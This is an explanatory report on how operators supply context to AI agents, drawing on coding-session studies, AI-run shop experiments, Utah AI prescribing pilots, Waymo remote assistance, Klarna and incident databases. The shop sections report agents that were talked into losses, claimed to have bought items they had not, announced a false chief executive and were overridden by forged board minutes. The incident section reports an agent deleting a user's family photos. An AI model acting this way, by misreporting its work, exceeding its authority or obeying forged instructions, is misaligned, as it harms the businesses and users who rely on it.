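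The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face, for instance, but can't explain how. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier whose help system followed a built-in plan of what they would do. The machine could detect an open cover or a pressed button but not what the users said to each other, so it gave the wrong help when they misunderstood it. She argued that plans help people prepare, but that people work out what to do from the circumstances they meet.

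Only some of what the bookkeeper knows is tacit in Polanyi's sense. The rule about phoning first could be written in one line, but nobody has written it down. How the bookkeeper predicts an angry customer's reaction is much harder to put into words.

### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of what operators' knowledge adds. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude classified the transcripts, and researchers did not read them.

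Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude also rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse. The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by specifying the rules for reconciling the accounts and noticing where the script breaks them.

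Claude judged whether users had achieved their goals. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counted as in trouble if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. The rates below come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and are reported separately for users in software jobs and everyone else.

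| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

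Most of the gain from operators' experience comes between novice and intermediate. In the migration, a bookkeeper with a working knowledge of the accounts would probably bring most of the benefit, so the company doesn't need an expert in accounting databases. The IT colleague who has never looked at the accounts might bring little.

Expertise seems to matter most when something has gone wrong. In troubled sessions, the rate of verified success falls to about a quarter of the overall rate for novices and about half for experts. The comparison is imperfect because experts get into trouble less often and on harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that experts' troubled sessions are worth about twice as much as novices', and suggests this may explain part of the gap in recovery. The difference in difficulty could also hide part of the experts' advantage, since harder problems should be harder to rescue.

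Experts also got more work from each message. A typical expert message triggered 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts may put more of the necessary context into each request, so the agent can go further before it needs them. But errors can spread further in a longer run, and experienced users interrupted more often in the earlier logs.

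### Knowing the problem and knowing how to code

Users' occupations made little difference to success. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software workers, and managers did slightly better than the software workers. Managers may be good at giving directions, but as Anthropic notes, they may also be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

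These results suggest that understanding the problem matters more than being able to program, but neither measure isolates programming skill. The expertise rating covers whatever knowledge the task requires, which for a software repair includes knowledge of the software. The study's own example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of the code. Occupation is a weak guide to programming skill because a lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent may have been programming for years. Claude could also infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

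The correlation also does not prove that expertise causes success. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and the two measures overlap. Asking the agent to verify its work can raise a user's expertise rating, and if a test then passes, that counts as evidence of success. Some of the gap in verified success may therefore come from the scoring. The gap in partial success depends less on such evidence, so it is harder to explain this way. The overlap could also make experts look less successful, because correcting the agent is a sign of expertise but pushback counts as a sign of failure.

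Experts may also have tidier projects, more time or more practice with Claude Code. The study doesn't track what happened to the results after the session, so a script that passed its tests counts as a success even if nobody used it. A stronger test would randomly assign people tasks inside and outside their own fields, then have judges rate the results without seeing the transcripts.

### How operators pass on what they know

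Smaller studies show in more detail how this knowledge reaches the agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers as each supervised an agent on a task from their own project, such as moving a blog to a new database. The developers thought aloud while they worked for about 40 minutes, then drew diagrams of how they supervise.

Park and colleagues compared these diagrams with Thomas Sheridan's model of how people supervise machinery such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that model, a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The researchers ended up with seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update assets.

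The last stage, in which Sheridan's supervisors used what they learned from one job to plan the next, matters most for social knowledge. The developers also turned guidance they kept repeating into something the agent could reuse. The bookkeeper might do this by adding the rule about phoning first to the agent's standing instructions. In Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues found developers doing the same, putting more effort into planning, and giving some of the supervision to other agents.

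The participants had seen Sheridan's model before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose. A 40-minute coding task also involves few customers or colleagues, so the study is better evidence of how developers teach an agent about a project than of how they teach it about people.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people about what they delegate to agents and when they step in. The amount of autonomy they gave agents varied much more between respondents than between one respondent's activities. Respondents stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. To notice any of these problems, an operator has to compare the work with what they intended, which they may not have stated anywhere.

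The differences between respondents could come from temperament as well as from what they know about their projects. Wu and colleagues cite a survey by Choudhuri and others that asked 448 Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI. Developers accepted less for work they were responsible for and more for demanding tasks. Those with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk also accepted more. An operator who rarely delegates may therefore have good reasons that nobody wrote down, or may just dislike risk.

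When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, respondents wanted reliability, but in more than half of the answers they also asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These features help an operator who can't list in advance everything the agent should know. If the agent copies the family's two accounts as if they belonged to strangers, the bookkeeper can see the mistake and undo it, even if they hadn't thought of the family beforehand.

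These answers come from an unrepresentative sample of volunteers, and the researchers discarded 251 of 583 submissions because people had apparently rushed through the questions. Operators can also lack context. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on the tests passing, according to Wu and colleagues.

### A shop run by Claude

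Running a shop depends more on reading people than most coding does. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while staff from the AI safety company Andon Labs restocked the shop.

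Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but its customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make it misbehave. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, orders for metal cubes surged, and Claudius sold some at a loss. It also gave discount codes to people who persuaded it to. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that staff made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

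Other mistakes had little to do with motives. Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sold online for $15.

The discounts are harder to classify. A human shopkeeper would soon have realised that colleagues were testing how much they could get away with. But Claudius was given a clear explanation of why the discount made no sense, agreed with it and still went back to offering discounts. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, telling Claudius more about its customers might not have been enough to stop the discounts.

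By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The company reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention" by its staff. During one agent's "Happy Hour", a customer talked it into selling $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 with the credit. The same agent accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

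Andon Labs found that staff and well-meaning customers could often put an agent back on track by reminding it of the profit goal or asking whether a plan was feasible. The agent already had the goal and the prices, so this help did not supply missing facts. Staff also reviewed some outgoing messages and stopped an email offering to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of a customer who had pretended to have a $1 million budget.

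### What better tools and supervision changed

In the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described in December, Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also had a customer database, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Payment links let it collect money before it ordered. It still couldn't pay for purchases itself, so every purchase required a person.

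Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Quoted prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The newer models, the tools and the procedures all arrived during the same period, and employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

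Supervision by another AI model helped less. Anthropic added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius and enforce sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots.

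Staff still had to correct mistakes about what people meant, what was legal and who was in charge:

| What the agents did | What they missed | Who stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to buy onions in January at a price fixed now | A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions | An employee who knew of the law |
| Offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge | Claudius had no authority to hire, and the wage was below California's minimum | Another employee |
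| Announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive | The vote was only to name Seymour, and one person had claimed many votes without evidence | The project's overseers |

The law on onions is public, so the agents could have looked it up, but they needed someone to suspect that an odd contract might be illegal. The false election required social knowledge. Most employees would have taken "Big Mihir" for a joke and known that a vote in a chat channel can't put a colleague in charge of the business.

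Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the shop. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice talked Claudius into cutting all its prices to zero. The second time, they used forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

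### From the fridge to staffed shops

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts that people could run the vending machine much better than the AI now does. He has an interest in that conclusion, but he also says that shops and cafés are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

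About 25 journalists at Fortune tested a newer agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff. This may be progress since the forged minutes, but the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, so Vendo may have refused because of the goods, not because it recognised the forgery. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

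An AI agent called Mona manages a café in Stockholm where people make the coffee. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that Mona ran on Google's Gemini and seemed to be struggling to make a profit. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs though the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

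An equipment list could show that there was no stove. A list would help less with the tomatoes, because Mona knew that the sandwiches were fresh but not which ingredients the staff would accept in them. A barista may not have thought to rule out canned tomatoes until they were delivered.

### Whether the context can be written down

Much of what operators know can probably reach agents if a company writes it down, gives its agents a memory and lets them search its records. Old emails may explain why the staff phone the largest customer, and a single note about the family's discount would spare the bookkeeper the same question in every future migration. The procedures in Project Vend helped, and Anthropic compares them to an institution's memory. The DelegationBench tests also showed that models can follow explicit limits well.

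Those tests gave the model the relevant rule. In daily work, an agent has to find the rule months later and recognise that it applies. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged training, but did not act on the policy until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit.

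Better models may well fix this kind of failure. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and by December 2026, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* pictured it running on Claude Fable 5.2. But agents also have to follow the rules they find, and in the coding logs, developers objected most often to agents breaking an explicit constraint.

Stronger models won't help if the staff never write the rule down. The bookkeeper may not think of the family's accounts until the agent gets them wrong. Staff may also prefer not to record that the finance manager signs anything on a Friday afternoon. Companies could get some of this knowledge by having the agent ask a few people, before it starts work, what usually goes wrong. This takes less effort than learning from each mistake.

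Written context also goes out of date. In the earlier worked example, a question took 4 minutes and a wrong guess wasted an hour, so an agent should ask when it is less than about 93% sure. Suppose it relies on a note that was correct when written, and 2% of such notes become wrong each month. After about four months, the chance that the note is still correct drops below 93%, and asking again becomes worthwhile. An old note can therefore do more harm than no note, because without it the agent would have been unsure and asked. It would help if notes included a date and the name of someone who can confirm them.

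| What the staff know | What a note can supply | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | The wrong invoice and what caused it | Judging whether a new change carries the same risk |
| Unwritten rules | The rule about phoning first | Allowing an exception |
| Who approves what | Names and spending limits | Giving the approval, or finding a stand-in |
| How people will react | A list of open disputes | Judging a customer's mood after this morning's call |
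| Which priority is real | A ranking of the owner's goals | Changing the ranking when the deadline slips |

An agent with access to everything the staff have written and said could probably make many of the judgments in the right-hand column. People misjudge customers too, and an agent that has read ten years of correspondence may predict a customer's reaction better than a new employee. Experiments could compare agents with people on these judgments, but the studies of operators described here did not.

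An agent can't look up an approval or a change of priority until someone with the right to decide has made it. Records can also mislead an agent about who has decided what, as the journalists' forged minutes did. To check a claim of authority, an agent needs a channel that customers can't write to, such as a direct message to the owner.

Luna's case shows the same division. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. It also reports that Luna thought the dismissal should take place in a conversation, so a person had to hold it. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Even if Luna had found its attendance policy after the third late shift, Andon Labs would still have had to approve the dismissal, because the company is the legal employer.

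## Field reports from medicine, driverless cars and customer service

Agents in medicine, driving and customer service depend more than coding agents do on people to catch errors and supply facts. A coding agent can run tests on its work in seconds, but no test shows that quickly whether a skin cream suits a patient. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that want to show their products work and from regulators defending pilots they approved. Doctors who object to automated prescribing have an interest too, since they are also protecting their own profession.

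### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and other skin treatments. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients prove their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

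Doctors check less of the AI's work as the pilot proceeds:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a handoff to a doctor.

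The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescribing has "hard stops", which are fixed rules that block a case or send it to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists them for patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in weekly and that those who aren't improving go to a clinician.

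The pilot starts with human approval of every prescription, much like a permission prompt, and ends with spot checks. The reviewers are better placed to catch errors than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, because judging the case is their whole task. But they may see only what the patient entered. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the AI and both physicians could miss it.

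### What a sample can detect

If each prescription has an independent chance e of being wrong, and a reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one error in n reviewed cases is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 1%, the probability of finding at least one error in 100 reviews is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so reviewers would find no errors about 37% of the time.

| Cases reviewed | 5% of prescriptions wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
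|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

A system that makes no errors in 100 cases could therefore still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. The first stage can reveal a system that often goes wrong, but it can't reliably reveal rare mistakes, which may be the most serious ones. The hard stops are difficult to test for the same reason. If 2% of applicants have a condition that should trigger one, the first 100 applicants will include only about two of them.

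Reviewers also miss errors. If one physician recognises half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one in 100 cases falls from 63% to 39%. A second physician who independently recognises half of them would raise the chance to 53%. The gain is smaller when both overlook the same errors, as they would with a fact missing from the questionnaire.

A system could fairly easily meet the 95% target by luck. If physicians would agree with it 92% of the time in the long run, it would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the general standard for such pilots is agreement across "hundreds of cases", which would make luck less important, but Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients.

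In the third stage, physicians would review 10% of prescriptions, which is 100 a month for a service with 1,000 but only 20 for a service with 200. At a 1% error rate, physicians reviewing 20 prescriptions would have only an 18% chance of seeing any error. If the larger service changed its model and its error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, physicians would still find at most one error in the next month's 100 reviews about 40% of the time. A small service would do better to review a fixed number of cases than a fixed percentage.

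A 10% sample catches only about one error in ten, so most affected patients depend more on the weekly check-ins and the review of every side effect than on the sample.

### What Utah learned from prescription renewals

Utah already had a pilot for a simpler task. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through Doctronic, whose AI covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and uses a national pharmacy database to check that the prescription is valid. It transfers harder cases to a doctor.

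The state published results from the first five months, when a physician had to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | What physicians concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
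| | First wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| | Neither accepted it | 22 |
| Passed the case to a physician (280) | The handoff was appropriate | 193 |
| | The handoff was overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, counting a recommendation as correct if either of two physicians accepted it. The first physician alone agreed 91% of the time. The second was consulted only to settle the first one's objections, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. This procedure wouldn't reveal cases where the first physician approved a renewal too readily. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic.

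The AI made about four unnecessary handoffs for every renewal that neither physician accepted. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but it would also let more unsuitable renewals through unless the AI got better at identifying them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases. That will be hard to achieve fully, because a physician's time costs money and each renewal brings in only $4.

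The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data on 2,317 requests from January to September, which the radio station KUER published in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. This is far below the 72% of cases in which it had recommended renewal, but the two figures may not be comparable, for example because many people may have started a request and never finished it.

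In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. The rate would be around 2% if these came from about 600 completed renewals, or 0.6% if they came from all 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total across 190 medicines. That averages little more than one per medicine, and a few common drugs would probably have made up most of the total. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

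### Facts the AI can't see

Agreement with reviewers is weak evidence that an AI has the context it needs if the reviewers judge a case from the same information. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need regular blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, note that Doctronic's public materials don't show that the AI can see test results or doctors' notes. If it can't, a patient whose thyroid levels have changed may answer every question truthfully and still get the wrong dose. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The same problem affects any agent that has to recognise for itself when it needs a person's help.

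Utah considered requiring access to patients' records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits against the information doctors nationwide usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable, since a hurried doctor may not open the record either. But a regular doctor can look things up when something seems odd, and may remember the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said that when patients return after six months, their history or situation has often changed.

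In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running and later set up a working group with the board, which gave feedback on Nolla's proposal before it started.

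The two companies' terms also differ on liability for mistakes. Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to set terms that limit its liability for medical harm from the AI's output. Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name, but in Nolla's third stage that physician may never have seen the prescription, so the name identifies who is responsible without showing that anyone checked it.

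Neither pilot has yet shown that patients are better off. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had left most measures of benefit for later stages.

### How a driverless car asks for help

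Nolla's physicians can take a day over a prescription, but a car in traffic may need a response within seconds. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has remote staff who respond to queries from its cars. The company calls this "fleet response" and has compared it to phoning a friend.

Suppose a driverless car comes to a row of traffic cones and can't determine which lane they close. It sends its camera views and a question to a remote worker, who can confirm that the left lane is closed or suggest a path around the cones. The car uses the answer as one input but still steers and brakes itself, and it can reject the suggested path if its sensors detect something in the way.

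This is closer to a clarification question than to a takeover. The car keeps driving itself, so a poor connection can't leave it without a driver while it is moving. The car also handles dangers that appear in the next half-second, which a person watching from another city would notice too late. The worker interprets the scene, for instance by recognising that a man waving his arms is directing traffic. A wrong interpretation can still cause the car to make a mistake.

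In February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This ratio works only if few cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported the next day that Waymo's cars had stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

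The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes still ask a person to confirm before it crossed. With so many signals dark at once, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road for a reply and added to the congestion.

Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so the number of successful crossings doesn't show how well the arrangement worked.

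A team can be large enough on every normal day and still fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a worker one minute. On average, about eight workers are busy at any moment. If the requests are independent, a team of 20 will almost always have someone free to answer at once. Then the power fails, and 300 cars reach unlit traffic lights within about a minute. Twenty workers can answer 20 cars a minute, so the last car waits about 15 minutes, even if no other requests come in.

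The average number of requests per day would not have predicted any of this, because a single event caused all of the requests. The model of many agents sharing one manager would treat each extra request as a delay to the others, but a company still has to allow for requests that arrive at the same time when deciding how many people to employ.

An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate case. In the worked example, staff who answer requests in order of arrival could waste their first answers on cars that are still blocked.

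Waymo paused its service during the outage. It told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. Normal service had resumed by Sunday evening, with most of the power restored, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The company then began updating the whole fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark signals with less hesitation. This is a better remedy than hiring enough people for the worst day, because they would have little to do on other days. Every car lacked the same information, so one message could replace hundreds of requests. But the update also removes some human checks when junctions are most chaotic. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes, which Waymo has not published.

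The update also deals with only one cause. A flood or an earthquake could produce a different question from every car at once, and might take down the phone network that carries the answers. The cars then need a safe way to wait, such as pulling over before they ask.

Office agents could face similar surges. If a bank changed the format of its statements overnight, agents at thousands of firms might ask their bookkeepers the same question the next morning. A harness that groups identical questions could let each firm answer once.

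### When a customer needs a person

AI customer service agents may hand a conversation to a person because the customer asks for one or because the agent still doesn't understand the request after a few attempts. Companies also have rules that send certain subjects, such as suspected fraud, threats of legal action or refunds above a set amount, to staff regardless of what the agent concludes. Some systems also hand over conversations when they detect signs of anger or distress, which a model can misread.

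Suppose a shopper has returned a pair of shoes, but the payment company still demands the money. The agent can see the order but no record of the return. It asks for a tracking number, confirms that the parcel reached the shop, and hands the case over because only an employee may cancel the debt. The employee needs to know who the customer is, which order is in dispute, what the agent has already checked, and what it has promised. The promises are especially important because the employee may otherwise contradict them.

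A short summary saves the employee time, but an agent that has misunderstood the problem will also summarise it wrongly. If the summary describes a late payment and the customer is complaining about a return, the employee will start on the wrong problem. The agent should therefore also pass on the original conversation and the reason for the handoff.

### Klarna's AI assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were about as satisfied as with human staff. Customers could still choose to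 speak to a person.

Klarna reported these figures itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. The comparison of times is also misleading if the assistant took the easier questions. Suppose two-thirds of chats are simple and take a person 5 minutes, while the rest are hard and take 23, for an average of 11. If the assistant takes all the simple chats and finishes them in 2 minutes, it saves 3 minutes on each, not the 9 found by subtracting 2 from the overall average.

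The same example shows why staff may feel little relief. The assistant handles two-thirds of the chats, but the hard ones left to staff previously took up 70% of their working time, so the human workload falls by only 30%. The average chat that reaches a person now takes 23 minutes. If a company cut its staff in proportion to the number of chats, customers with hard problems would have to wait.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely and on demand so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant's role kept growing, although many commentators described the change as a retreat from AI. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million.

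Klarna seems to have concluded that it still needs good staff to handle the conversations it can't automate. Its figures don't show which cases went wrong, or whether the cause was poor answers from the assistant, late handoffs or too few staff to receive them. The repeat enquiry rate comes closest to measuring errors, but it doesn't count customers who give up instead of asking again.

### Where the context is and how long it can wait

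| Setting | Who holds the missing context | How soon an answer must come | Whether the action can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New acne prescription | The patient, or a doctor who has treated them | Usually within days | The patient can stop the treatment, but side effects may last |
| Prescription renewal | The patient's regular doctor and the laboratory | Before the tablets run out | A doctor can change the next supply, not the doses already taken |
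| Driverless car | A person looking at the same scene, or the city and its power company | Within seconds in traffic | A car can end a needless wait, but nobody can undo a collision |
| Customer service | The customer, the shop, or an employee allowed to make exceptions | Minutes in a chat, days in a dispute | The company can usually return money, but may lose the customer |

A delay for review matters least for the acne prescription, because a patient who has had spots for months can wait another day. Utah's plan to drop that review after 100 patients therefore saves physicians' time more than it helps patients in a hurry. For renewals, asking the patient for more detail won't help much when the answer is in a laboratory's files, so access to records would help more than having another physician read the same form.

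A driverless car can't rely on a reply from a person that may take minutes, and stopping affects everyone behind it, so it needs as much context as possible before it sets off. Mistakes in customer service are easier to correct. Klarna can refund a wrong charge the next day if the customer can reach someone with the authority to do it.

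## Incident reports: when correction came too late or failed

Field reports come mostly from companies describing systems they consider successful. Incident databases, by contrast, mainly collect news reports of AI systems that caused harm. These databases are useful for studying failed corrections because the person involved has often published what they tried and what the agent did next.

### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

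Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents by how the interaction between people and AI agents broke down. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for known agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They discarded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and people.

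Wang and colleagues define agents broadly, so many of the incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants. They classified 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or observed. Coding agents mostly belong in the high-autonomy group.

Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had 12 failure modes, and an incident can show several of them. The same two researchers then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. These scores show that the two shared an understanding of the categories,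 but they had also written the definitions, so people who hadn't written them might agree less.

Six of the modes concern correction. The percentages here are calculated from the published counts.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 38 | 4% | 8% |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 10% | 15% |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 25% | 16% |
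| No timely intervention | 60 | 1% | 22% |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 6% | 7% |
| No effective repair | 42 | 5% | 8% |

### How the failures change

When people can't fully see what a system with little autonomy is doing, they usually miss a single action. For example, an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. With an agent that works alone, people can lose sight of the whole job. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photos had disappeared.

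People also have less control when they delegate a long task to an agent. They have to set the limits beforehand and rely on the agent to keep to them, whereas a person talking to a chatbot can at least repeat an instruction after each reply, even if the chatbot ignores it.

When an AI system has little autonomy, the errors people miss are mostly in a finished product that somebody could check, such as the invented references in a A$440,000 report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. An agent that keeps working can build on its error or put it into live use. Lovable's coding agent reversed the logic of an access check, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

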